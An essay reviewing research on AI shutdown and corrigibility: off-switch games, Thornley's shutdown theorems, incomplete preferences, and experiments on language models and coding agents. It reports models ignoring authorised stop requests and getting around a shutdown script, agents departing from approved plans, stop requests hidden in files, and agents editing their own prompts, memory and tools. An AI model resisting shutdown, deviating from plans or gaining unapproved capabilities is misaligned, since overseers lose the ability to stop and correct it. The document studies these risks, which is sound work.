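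The game also assumes that the robot can learn what the human wants only from her. Suppose the robot could find out for itself whether the act is good, but doing so reduced the payoff by 1. It could then expect 5, and if she errs more than 1 time in 14, that is more than it could expect from waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot in this position might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies a version in which the human and the robot each know things that the other doesn't. Giving either of them more information can make the robot wait more often or less often, even when both follow the best joint strategy.

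### An agent with no preference about when it stops

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) looks for an agent that doesn't need to be unsure of its goal. It should shut down when someone presses a button, not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. He proves three theorems that suggest agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press, even when they have to give something up to do so.

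In his first theorem, as Thorstad explains it, the agent can make a button press less likely, make it more likely, or leave the button alone. The agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. The theorem assumes that the agent cares only about what follows and has no objection to tampering itself.

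*The Shutdown Problem*, another version of the paper, adds that a more patient agent will sacrifice more to manipulate the button. For example, an agent that receives a reward of 1 per step while it runs would give up as much as 10 to avoid immediate shutdown if its discount factor is 0.9, and as much as 100 if it is 0.99.

It therefore seems that an agent will leave the button alone only if it has no preference between stopping early and running on. Indifference isn't enough if the agent prefers some long runs to others. Suppose its job is to make money, so it prefers a long run that makes $2 to one that makes $1. If it is indifferent between stopping early and making $1, it must prefer making $2 to stopping early. If it is indifferent between stopping early and making $2, it must prefer stopping early to making $1. It can't be indifferent in both comparisons, so in at least one of them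 it will care when it stops.

This argument assumes that the agent either ranks every pair of outcomes or is indifferent between them. An agent with incomplete preferences can leave the options in both comparisons unranked. This differs from indifference, because a small improvement to one option need not make the agent prefer it. Someone who can't decide between life as a cellist and life as a vet probably still can't decide if the vet's salary rises by £100. Thornley proposes agents that have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such agents want to make more money in the time they have, but don't rank a short run against a long one.

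Such an agent also needs a way to compare gambles. Suppose it earns 3 if it stops early and 10 if it stops late, and there is a 90% chance that someone will stop it early. By giving up 1, it can disable the button and lower that chance to 10%. Leaving the button alone is worth

$$0.9\cdot 3+0.1\cdot 10=3.7,$$

and disabling it is worth

$$0.1\cdot 2+0.9\cdot 9=8.3.$$

An ordinary agent disables the button. Under the proposal, the agent compares its options separately for each time it might stop. If it stops early, it gets 3 by leaving the button alone and 2 by disabling it. If it stops late, it gets 10 by leaving the button alone and 9 by disabling it. The agent leaves the button alone because that is better in both cases.

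This works because disabling the button always requires the agent to give something up. If tampering required no sacrifice, or happened as a side effect of useful work, the rule wouldn't forbid it. The rule also doesn't determine whether the agent should make an investment that loses money if the agent stops early and makes money if it stops late, so the agent will need other principles for many ordinary decisions.

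### Trading A for B and B for a worse A

Incomplete preferences seem to make an agent easy to exploit. Let A be a long run that earns 10, A− a long run that earns 9, and B a short run that earns 3. The agent prefers A to A− but doesn't rank B against either of them. If it holds A, it may swap it for B, because it doesn't prefer A to B. It may then swap B for A− for the same reason, and end up with something worse than it started with. A *money pump* is a series of trades like this, where the agent's preferences allow each trade but the agent ends up plainly worse off.

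An agent with circular preferences would want to make each trade, but this one could have refused. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen proposes a rule under which it would always refuse in time. The agent chooses among whole plans, which are to keep A, to swap once and keep B, or to swap twice and end with A−. The last plan is worse than the first, so the agent rules it out. It may still swap A for B, but it then refuses A− because it could have had A.

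Petersen proves that this rule protects naive choosers from foreseeably ending up worse off than they needed to, provided that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what they plan to do after it. The rule protects sophisticated choosers even without that condition, and resolute choosers avoid the problem by sticking to their original plan. Under the rule, agents use the past only to decide between options that their present preferences already allow, so it is less demanding than McClennen's resoluteness, which can require acting against a present preference.

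Under this rule, an agent that holds B and always refuses A− behaves as though it preferred B to A−. After enough such choices, it might act like an agent with complete preferences, which Petersen calls *trammelling*. Thornley's argument suggests that such an agent would tamper with the button.

His reply, developed with Eric Chen, is that we shouldn't confuse what an agent does with what it had to do. They describe a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but its choice of direction was still arbitrary. Similarly, if an agent knew from the start which choices it might face, its later behaviour only carries out a plan it picked arbitrarily. For agents that don't know what choices are coming and face no chance events, Petersen proves limits on how far their preferences can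 fill in. Their preferences don't fill in at all unless new options appear, and then the number of options the agent can't rank against each other limits the effect.

This reply shows that the agent had no preference when it picked its plan, but people may want to stop it later. If it has passed up a chance to stop early with 3, it will refuse a later offer to stop early with 2, and so act as though it wanted to keep running. Defenders of the proposal answer that trammelling only settles choices between options the agent hasn't ranked and doesn't reverse its existing preferences. The agent already prefers leaving the button alone to giving up 1 to disable it, so it still won't tamper. I find this convincing as long as tampering always requires the agent to give something up.

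The agent might also control on which occasions people stop it. If people were going to stop it early half the time, it could keep that proportion the same but arrange for the stops to come when it had little left to earn. It would seem neutral about how long it ran, but people could no longer choose when to stop it.

Incomplete preferences also cause trouble with gambles more generally. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, over a rich enough range of outcomes, they can't satisfy both of two attractive principles. One is independence, one of the four axioms behind expected utility. The other is, roughly, that an agent shouldn't prefer one gamble to another unless it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. The paper gives up independence, so an agent without complete preferences may have to depart from standard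 decision theory on independence as well as completeness.

### Training agents to be neutral about how long they run

Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues tried to train agents of this kind in 2026. In their experiments, as Thorstad describes them, an agent moves around a small grid, collects coins and can press a button that makes the game last longer. The training method reduces the agent's reward if it keeps choosing games of the same length. The researchers wanted the agent to vary the length at random while collecting as many coins as it could in the time available.

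They score *neutrality* by

$$-\sum_l p_l\log_2 p_l,$$

where $p_l$ is the probability that the game has length $l$. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, one that chooses the longer game 90% of the time scores about 0.47, and one that always chooses it scores 0. *Usefulness* is the number of coins the agent collects as a share of the most it could have collected in a game of that length, averaged over the lengths it chooses. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

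An agent can score high on usefulness and still collect far fewer coins than it could have. Suppose an agent can collect at most 1 coin in a short game and 10 in a long one. An ordinary agent always extends the game and gets 10. A perfectly neutral agent extends it half the time and gets 5.5 on average, but both have a usefulness of 1. If the long game offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5, which is 49.5 fewer than the ordinary agent. Thorstad calls this loss a *safety tax* and points out that it has no upper limit. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

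Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they shouldn't pay their taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they would rather have kept the money. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the neutral agent ignores how its acts affect how long it runs. Ignoring this is plainly a mistake for the taxpayer, but it is the intended design for an agent that people need to be able to stop. The size of the drawback depends on how often the agent would have had a good reason to keep itself running.

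The experiments also don't show that an agent would leave the button alone, since one that presses it half the time to delay its own shutdown is still interfering half the time. The hope is that an agent trained to have no preference about length would leave the button alone if pressing it meant giving something up. High neutrality in a game where pressing requires no sacrifice doesn't establish this.

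### A request to stop can change the choice

Thorstad thinks Thornley's first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. The dog prefers to eat it until the request, and then prefers not to.

A request to stop can affect an agent in two ways. First, it may be evidence that something is about to go wrong. If carrying on is worth 10 when all goes well and −500 in a disaster, and the agent puts the chance of disaster at 1%, the expected value of carrying on is 4.9. If an urgent request raises that chance to 5%, the expected value falls to −15.5, so the agent prefers to shut down. This is how the robot in the off-switch game responds to people. Second, a request may matter to an agent that cares about what people want, because disabling the button after being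 told to stop is disobedience. Such an agent violates Thornley's assumption that agents care only about the consequences of tampering.

Thornley argues that it would be difficult to train a reliable aversion to tampering, or to create agents that always do what we want. Thorstad accepts that agents won't always do what we want, but says that failing to do so is very different from causing an existential catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He wants a separate argument that agents will care little enough about human wishes to do that.

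Thornley and Thorstad could both be right about the theorem, but they disagree about what designers can safely assume. Thornley looks for an agent that people could stop even if its goals turned out badly, while Thorstad's reply depends on the agent caring about people or trusting what they know. If designers could count on that, they would have much less need for incomplete preferences, but the off switch is there partly in case they are wrong about the agent. Thorstad's criticism also mainly concerns shutdown that would prevent a catastrophe, so an agent might accept shutdown in that case and still resist a routine interruption.

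### Putting obedience before the task

Another approach is to make accepting shutdown more important to the agent than anything it could gain from its task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this with the two approaches above. (Under a non-Archimedean utility, no amount of one good can make up for losing some of another.)

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five separate scores, for deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects, and doing the task. The agent combines them with weights far enough apart that gains on less important scores can never make up for a loss on a more important one. For example, suppose the task can earn at most 1 in total and ignoring a shutdown request loses 10. However well the agent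 expects the task to go, ignoring the request leaves it at least 9 worse off.

This works only if the task score has an upper limit. If the task could earn 50, the agent could take a penalty of 10 and still come out ahead. Nayebi proves that an agent built this way is corrigible in a version of the off-switch game where neither the human nor the agent sees everything. He extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents. If the agent has learned its scores imperfectly or plans imperfectly, the guarantee only limits the probability of a violation.

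The scores still have to detect the situations that matter. If the agent in the example thinks a request has only a 5% chance of being genuine, it expects to lose 0.5 by ignoring the request, so it may ignore it for a task worth 1. A larger penalty would help here but would also make the agent easier to stop with a false request. Designers using Nayebi's construction therefore still have the difficult job of training each score to work in unfamiliar conditions.

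Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever violate corrigibility, although a procedure can check this over a fixed, finite period. An agent that could rewrite itself without restriction would raise the same difficulty, because its designers' proofs would apply only to the version they built.

### When people ask language models to stop

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) interrupted recorded software tasks with requests to stop and observed how seven language models responded. The models could check whether a request came from an authorised operator. They complied in the great majority of cases, but every model sometimes failed to, and some carried on even after confirming that the request was genuine. Compliance generally fell when the researchers removed the ability to check.

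They also hid unauthorised requests in files that the models read while working. The models most willing to obey genuine requests tended to be the easiest to stop this way. Compliance alone is therefore a poor measure of corrigibility, because corrigibility covers only authorised requests.

The reason models carry on is less clear. They often said the request looked suspicious or that they wanted to finish the task, but Biyani and colleagues caution that such statements don't establish a model's real motive. In an earlier experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad discusses, a few models got around a shutdown script and kept solving maths problems. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that explaining how to shut down, or why, eliminated this behaviour in the three models they tested. Some apparent resistance may therefore come from unclear instructions.

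When models could check who was asking, they complied most readily if the request said that the task had been cancelled. We would expect this if they usually carry on to finish their work, since cancellation removes that reason. An agent that wanted to keep its options open would have as much reason to resist after a cancellation as before it. A more direct test would be to offer a model that has finished all its work a way to delay shutdown in exchange for a small penalty.

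## How closely coding agents keep to a given plan

Someone who approves an agent's plan without preventing or penalizing departures from it has to rely on the agent's record of following plans. Three studies from 2026 provide such records for agents built on language models. In each study, the plan is only text the model can read, and nothing stops the model from departing from it.

### Scoring a run against its plan

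*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model read files, edit code and run commands. The runs used GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, none of which is a current flagship. The main tasks were 497 reported problems in open-source software from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. SWE-agent's standard plan has four phases: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch.

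A program assigned every action to a phase, and its labels agreed almost perfectly with those of two researchers on a sample of 320 actions. Liu and colleagues then gave each run three scores. Coverage $c$ is the share of planned phases that appear at all. Order $o$ is the largest share of planned phases that first appear in the planned sequence. Fidelity $f$ falls below 1 when the agent adds phases that the plan doesn't contain. Overall compliance is

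$$(c\cdot o\cdot f)^{1/3}.$$

An agent that follows the plan except for reproducing the bug before navigating has order $o=3/4$ and scores 0.91. One that never reproduces the bug scores 0.83, because a missing phase lowers both coverage and order. One that only navigates and patches still scores 0.63, so the score isn't the percentage of the plan that the agent carried out.

Besides the standard plan, the researchers tried giving the agents no plan, leaving out a phase, adding work, changing the order, and repeating the standard plan every five steps. The table shows average compliance with the plan in force, first for runs that solved the problem and then for runs that didn't.

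| Plan | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Devstral-small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reproduction | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.80 / 0.76 |
| No validation | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.68 / 0.46 | 0.83 / 0.83 |
| Existing tests added at start and end | 0.79 / 0.82 | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.65 / 0.34 | 0.91 / 0.89 |
| Summary added at end | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.68 / 0.44 | 0.92 / 0.89 |
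| Patch before reproduction | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.49 | 0.84 / 0.81 |
| Standard plan, repeated | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.71 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.91 |

Adding a summary hardly changed compliance for any model except DeepSeek-R1, so for the other three that row closely approximates compliance with the unrepeated standard plan. DeepSeek-R1's low scores are partly due to formatting errors. With the summary added, it wrote commands in the wrong format in 413 runs, and a run that ends this way is weak evidence of whether the model would have kept to the plan.

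The other models departed from the plan in different ways. DeepSeek-V3 rarely did anything outside the plan but often skipped phases or did them out of order. Devstral-small did all four phases in order but also ran the project's existing tests. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug, especially when the problem was easy.

A high score doesn't show that a model is following the plan, because it might have done the same things anyway. With no plan, most Devstral-small runs still went through the four standard phases. When the plan put patching before writing the reproduction test, the model often still reproduced the bug first. But plans did have some influence, since Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less consistently with a plan that left out that phase than with no plan.

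### Reminders, poor plans and a flawed benchmark

All four models solved more problems when the plan was repeated, but only DeepSeek-V3 followed it more closely. Liu and colleagues suggest that a plan loses influence as error messages and file contents pile up after it. This could explain why DeepSeek-V3 departed from the plan, but it is unlikely to be the main reason for GPT-5 mini, which kept skipping phases even when the plan was repeated every five steps.

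All four models also solved more problems with the standard plan than with none, though the difference was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small. An incomplete plan was worse than no plan. GPT-5 mini did much worse when the plan omitted validation, the phase in which it usually caught and repaired its own bad patches. DeepSeek-V3, which tended to skip validation anyway, did only slightly worse. DeepSeek-R1's results add little evidence, because removing the reproduction phase led to badly formatted commands in 349 of its runs.

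Even the standard plan sometimes hindered the models. Each model solved between 11 and 34 problems without the plan that it had failed with it. When the researchers counted only problems that the model failed in all three runs with the plan, between 4 and 16 remained. In these cases the model had typically written a faulty reproduction test and then kept changing its patch to pass that test.

These comparisons depend on SWE-bench Verified, a flawed benchmark of 500 problems. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them (about 82) had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

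Four claims depend on solve rates: that the standard plan helps, that reminders improve results, that a poor plan is worse than none, and that compliant runs succeed more often. The evidence for the last was already weak, since the association was statistically significant for only two of the four models. The claims about which phases the models skipped, added or reordered depend only on the recorded steps, as does the finding that reminders raised DeepSeek-V3's compliance.

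Faulty tests alone would probably shrink the differences between plans without reversing them. If the tests rejected every correct solution to 82 of the 500 problems, a true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as about 8.4, provided the gap was the same on those problems as on the rest. Memorised solutions are a bigger worry. A model that has memorised a fix doesn't need a plan, and an instruction to write tests first may only interfere. Such a model also has less need to reproduce the bug, so the recorded steps may be accurate for these problems but not typical of unfamiliar ones. On 31 problems from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that is less likely to be in the training data, compliance was 13% lower on average.

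### Plans that agents write themselves

An agent might keep more closely to a plan it wrote itself. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B write a plan and then act one step at a time with the plan still in view. The tasks were household chores in the text-based simulation ALFWorld, web browsing in Mind2Web and WebArena, and the problems from SWE-bench Verified.

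Their measure is stricter than Liu and colleagues' score. A run keeps its plan only if every checkable step matches some action, in the declared order, though the agent may do other things in between. A run that swapped two of four steps would score 0.91 on the earlier measure but fail this one. Depending on the model, agents kept their plans in 22% to 27% of runs on ALFWorld, 28% to 45% on Mind2Web and 12% to 25% on SWE-bench Verified. The WebArena figures are higher but uncertain, because they are 42% to 68% in the paper's table and 66% to 69% in its text.

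Agents scored lower on longer plans, partly because the measure is all-or-nothing. An agent with the same 80% chance of carrying out each step would complete a five-step plan 33% of the time and a ten-step plan 11% of the time. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 39% for plans of four or five steps to 31% for six or seven, which is no steeper than a constant chance per step would predict. On ALFWorld, Gemma-4-26B fell from 50% to 5%, where a constant chance per step would predict a fall to only about 36%, so it does seem to have more trouble keeping to longer plans.

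The measure also counts some permitted changes as failures. The models could choose between several types of plan, including a "sequential" one that the agent may revise as it learns more. The check always used the steps as first declared, even for these plans. One sequential plan had the agent fetch two pillows one after the other. The agent found both on the same armchair and tried to pick up the second before delivering the first, a change that someone who had approved the plan would probably not object to.

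People disagree about such cases too. Two annotators judged the same 100 ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The automatic check agreed with them about as well, at 0.31 and 0.34. The percentages are therefore rough estimates, and what they measure is poorly defined.

Oota and colleagues also built programs that take the model through its plan step by step. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded in 48% of tasks when the plan was only advice, 56% when a program held it to a fixed plan, and 63% when the program let it revise the remaining steps. Allowing revision worked better than fixing the plan for all three models on ALFWorld, but fixing the plan worked better for two of the three on SWE-bench Verified. These results fit the earlier calculation, in which sticking rigidly to a plan helps only if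 an agent often drops good plans by mistake. But the programs also changed how often the model was called and what it was asked, so better adherence may not explain the whole gain.

### Standing instructions in real projects

Developers often give coding agents instructions in a file such as AGENTS.md, which the agent loads at the start of each session. Unlike a plan, which has a beginning and an end, an instruction such as "use this naming style" applies to every relevant change. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared these instruction files with 6,541 commits, or saved sets of changes, that Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex made in 268 public repositories.

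They used one language model to extract instructions from the files and another to write a short program that checked each instruction. Of the 14,902 candidate instructions, they kept the 6,552 that were explicit, told the agent to do something concrete, and would leave visible evidence in the files. "Run the linter" fails the last condition because the finished code doesn't show whether the agent ran it. They obtained a usable checking program for 4,123 of the 6,552 and found at least one relevant commit for 2,053.

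Mean compliance was 59.8%, but few instructions were near that figure. For 54.4% of instructions, agents complied in every relevant commit, and for 37.3% they complied in none, leaving only 8.3% in between. Small samples explain part of this split, since half of the instructions had three relevant commits or fewer, and an instruction with only one must score either 0% or 100%. But they can't explain all of it, because 86% of instructions with five or more relevant commits were also at 0% or 100%. If agents had followed every instruction with a probability of 0.6, independently each time, at most 9% of these instructions would have scored 0% or 100%.

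Faulty checks could produce the same split. Voria and colleagues inspected 94 of the checking programs and found that only 71.3% correctly implemented their instructions. A common fault was to treat an example in the instruction, such as a particular file name, as a requirement, which could lead a program to mark every commit as non-compliant. Many programs reported compliance whenever they found no violation, even if there was nothing relevant to check. The programs also examined whole files rather than just the agent's changes, so an agent could be blamed for a violation that was already there.

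Copilot's mean compliance was 66.0%, compared with 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. Only the gap between Copilot and Claude Code remained when the comparison was limited to instructions with more evidence, and it may reflect differences in what their files asked for. The study also did not test agents without the instruction, so an agent counted as compliant might, for example, have used the required naming style without being told.

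### Why an agent leaves its plan

All three studies measure whether an agent's behaviour matches a written plan. When it doesn't, there are at least four possible explanations. The agent may have *forgotten* the plan, so that the text no longer affects its choices. It may have *misread* the plan and be faithfully carrying out something else. It may have *revised* the plan because it learned something that the plan's author would have accepted as grounds for an exception. Or it may understand the plan and have learned nothing new, but *prefer* something else. That preference could be a goal, a dislike of extra work or a habit from training.

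It is hard to tell why GPT-5 mini skips the reproduction test on easy problems. Skipping it could be a sensible revision of the plan if the bug report already says where the fault is, or it could be a way to save effort that happens to do little harm on these problems. The compliance score is the same in both cases. Devstral-small's habit of reproducing bugs first looks more like a preference, since it did the same with no plan, but this order may also work better.

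An experiment could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time. The plan would tell a coding agent to save a test in a particular folder before editing any code, a step it had almost never taken unprompted in control runs. Just before the first edit, the researchers would pause the run and copy it. They would ask one copy what the plan requires next and then discard that copy, so the question couldn't act as a reminder. The other copies would continue under different conditions.

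| Explanation | Answer from the discarded copy | Change that should most reduce skipping |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | doesn't know | repeating the plan word for word |
| Misreading | describes a different step | repeating it in clearer words |
| Good reason | correct, and names the exception | removing the fact that justifies the exception |
| Preference | correct | making the step quicker, or closer to the agent's habits |

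To test whether an agent skips steps for good reasons, the plan's author would list acceptable exceptions in advance, such as a colleague having already written the test that the plan calls for. The researchers would then add that fact to some copies and keep it out of the rest. If the agent skipped the step in 90% of copies with the fact and 40% without it, it would be responding to a good reason but also skipping the step without one.

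Suppose repeating the plan cut the 40% skip rate to 30%, and repeating it in clearer words cut it to 25%. About 10 points would then be due to forgetting and 5 to misreading. If the rate then fell to 5% when saving the test took a single command, most of the remaining 25% would be due to reluctance to do the work.

A reminder can also work by making the step seem more important. The researchers could check this by looking separately at runs whose discarded copy had described the step correctly. If reminders helped just as much in those runs, emphasis would be a likely explanation, though not the only one. A model can sometimes state a plan without using it to choose what to do, as with the models that played four-in-a-row. The experiment also requires the plan and the agent's tools to stay fixed, which the researchers couldn't assume if the agent could edit its own instructions.

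## Language-model agents that edit their own prompts, tools and permissions

An agent built on a language model can edit its scaffold (the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model) while it works. It can, for example, rewrite a standing instruction or save a script as a new tool. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, the agent usually changes the model itself less directly, by producing transcripts and evaluations that a training procedure uses to update the model's parameters. Edits to the scaffold are faster and easier to reverse than these updates.

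In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Lin, Deng and colleagues set three conditions for calling an agent self-evolving. Some measure of success must guide its changes, the changes must outlast the session, and the agent must decide when and what to change without a person approving each step. An agent that only stores every conversation fails the first condition, and one that needs approval for every edit fails the third. They also distinguish creating a tool from changing the permission system that governs how the agent uses its tools. A bookkeeping agent would do the first by writing a new reconciliation script, and the second by editing the program that controls its access to the ledger.

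### Six models that rewrote their own instructions

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six language models tools to rewrite their own system prompt, the text a model reads before each conversation. Every run started with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new one, held test conversations with a copy of itself that used the draft, and then adopted it, abandoned it, or declared that no further change would help. Whenever the model adopted a draft, it left a message for the next version and the cycle began again, normally for up to 20 versions.

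Stroganov tried three instructions, all of which said that stopping was acceptable. One gave the model no goal and left it free to do nothing. Another told it to create a happier version of itself, and the third told it to create a better version and decide for itself what "better" meant. Each model ran three times with each instruction, for a total of 54 runs. The table shows how many runs ended with the model declaring itself finished.

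| Model | No goal | Happier | Better | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 9 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 9 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 9 |

GPT-4o finished in 11% of its runs. Stroganov let one of the unfinished runs continue to 101 versions, and it still didn't stop. Grok-4's three unfinished runs ended after 18 or 19 versions because they reached a technical limit on text length.

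Stroganov concludes that stopping depends more on the model than on the instruction. This is clearly true of the two Claude models, which always stopped. But the instruction strongly affected the other four models, which stopped in 9 of 12 runs with no goal, 3 of 12 when told to become happier, and 1 of 12 when told to become better. The rate for any one model under one instruction is weak evidence, since one different run would change it by 33 percentage points.

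The models also differed in how readily they accepted their own proposals. Opus rejected 72% of its drafts and held about 14 test conversations per version. GPT-4o rejected 4% and held about three. Many of the edits GPT-4o adopted were cosmetic. In one, it replaced "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Innovative" with "Pioneering", kept the same eight sections, and described the result as a significant improvement. Grok-4 similarly added the words "health literacy" to a list and called this a genuine step forward. Sonnet, by contrast, cut its prompt from 269 words to eight in one run.

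### Did the edits improve anything?

Stroganov tested whether the edits made under the "better" instruction were real improvements by generating new answers to test questions the models had written, using both the old and new prompts. The same model, using the old prompt, then judged which answer was better without knowing which prompt had produced it. It judged each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and Stroganov counted a verdict only if it was the same both times.

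For Opus, the new prompt won 7 of 10 comparisons and lost 1. Most of the wins came from its first version, which replaced an empty prompt. For GPT-5.1, the new prompt won 3 of 18 and lost 8, often because its answers had become longer and less concrete. For GPT-4o, all 20 verdicts changed when the order of the answers was reversed. A judge that always favoured the answer in a particular position would produce this result even if one answer was much better, so the result may reflect GPT-4o's poor judgement as well as the similarity of its prompts. Poor judgement would also explain why GPT-4o kept editing, since it used the same judgement to decide which drafts to adopt.

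Stroganov also looked through 631 notes in which the models evaluated drafts or explained their decisions. None considered that a draft might have done well in a test by chance. Suppose an edit makes no difference, so that the new version looks better in a single test half the time. A model that adopts an edit after one favourable test will adopt about 10 out of 20 such edits. If it required five favourable tests out of five, it would adopt

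$$20\cdot\left(\tfrac12\right)^5\approx 0.6$$

of them on average. Careless choices of this kind are what allowed errors to compound in the self-modifying agents that Tětek and colleagues analysed, though GPT-4o's prompts mostly changed their wording without getting clearly worse.

The prompts were more consistent in the values they expressed. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model, and no model wrote itself a goal of deceiving people or gaining power. In 22 of the 54 runs, however, the model at some point dropped its wording for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty. These omissions are less important because the experiment never changed the underlying trained model, which can behave helpfully without the word "helpful" in its prompt. A model can also mislead people even if its prompt praises honesty. The results are therefore evidence of what models write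 when asked to describe a better or happier version of themselves, but only weak evidence of whether their behaviour would stay the same.

All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer models might behave differently. Stroganov discloses that Claude helped write the paper, which could be a source of bias because the Claude models did well in the comparison. The recorded runs are public, so other researchers can check the counts.

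When told to become happier, GPT-5.1 wrote itself a growing list of what Stroganov calls permissions. One was "It is okay to plainly like how you work." Others allowed it to feel glad or to relax into its constraints. By version 20, its prompts were between about 900 and 2,800 words long. Unlike the bookkeeper's write access, these permissions are statements about feelings, and they gave GPT-5.1 no access to any file, tool or account it didn't already have.

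### Undoing an edit without undoing its effects

A prompt is easy to restore if someone has kept a copy, but restoring it doesn't undo the agent's changes to its memory and tools. Suppose a bookkeeping agent adds "settle small mismatches quickly" to its prompt on Monday. On Tuesday, it notes in its memory that it overwrote six entries and nobody complained. On Wednesday, it saves a script that overwrites such entries automatically. If its supervisor deletes the new line from the prompt on Thursday, the agent still has the note and the script.

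An agent's description of itself affects what it notices and stores in memory, and those memories may later become training data for the model. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) calls this process a ratchet. Each step is harder to inspect and reverse than the one before. A reviewer can read a stored note but can't easily tell how much it will influence a later decision, and a change to the model's parameters may be visible only in its behaviour. Restoring the original description achieves less the longer a reviewer waits.

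Tallam tested this with GPT-4.1 mini. The original self-description called for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty, and the edited one called for brief, decisive answers with few caveats. In the memory phase, the agent dealt with users who repeatedly rewarded speed and confidence, and chose which interactions to store. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories. The agent answered five questions, such as whether to approve a vendor's contract, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers.

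| Condition | Decisive style | Thoroughness |
|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memories | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| Edited description, with memories | 7.0 | 3.8 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 4.0 |

The share of the change in style that remained after the description was back to normal is

$$\frac{5.4-2.0}{7.0-2.0}=0.68.$$

The same calculation for thoroughness gives 0.94, so the figure of two thirds depends heavily on which quality is measured. Neither number is precise, because both come from five questions, one family of models and a model as the judge.

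The experiment also lacks a control agent that kept the original description throughout. Such an agent might have learned the same lesson, because the memories came from users who wanted quick, confident answers. If it also scored 5.4, the edit to the description would have had no lasting effect, and the whole remaining change would be due to the users. Tallam's result shows that restoring a description doesn't cancel the influence of memory, but not that the edit caused the memories to have that influence.

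The obvious remedy is to restore everything at once. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running agents, developed mainly at Amazon, that records each agent's conversation and saves the old contents of a file before the agent changes it. Someone can then restore both the agent's files and the conversation it sees to an earlier point. In the bookkeeper's case, this would remove the note and the script along with the line in the prompt. But it would also remove anything useful the bookkeeper had learned since Monday, and it can't retrieve a message or file already sent to another machine.

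Checking sooner reduces both losses. Tallam recommends that reviewers base their schedule on the deepest part of the agent that is changing, rather than the part that is easiest to read. For example, a monthly review of the agent's prompt offers little protection if the agent writes memories every hour.

### When an approved plan covers more than the approver considered

Suppose a person approves an agent's plan to read a folder of company files and write a report. The agent can't use the network, so the person doesn't consider what would happen if the files' contents left the company. To draw charts for the report, the agent then installs a package that can also send data over the network. The plan hasn't changed, but the agent can now follow it in ways that send company data elsewhere, such as by having an outside service draw a chart.

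If the report is worth 10 and a leak would lose the company 1,000, the approver was right to accept the plan when a leak was impossible. If the package raises the chance of a leak to 2%, the plan is worth

$$10-0.02\cdot 1{,}000=-10.$$

The approver would have refused it at any chance above 1%.

An approval therefore makes sense only for a plan together with the configuration that will carry it out. Let $R(P,C)$ be the set of effects an agent could have while following plan $P$ with configuration $C$. The approver considered $R(P,C_0)$. After the agent installs the package, its configuration is $C_1$, and the approver hasn't considered anything in

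$$R(P,C_1)\setminus R(P,C_0),$$

which means the effects that are possible now but weren't before. The package has given the agent a new capability without any new permission. Nobody authorised it to use the network, but nobody blocked the network either, because the agent had no way to use it.

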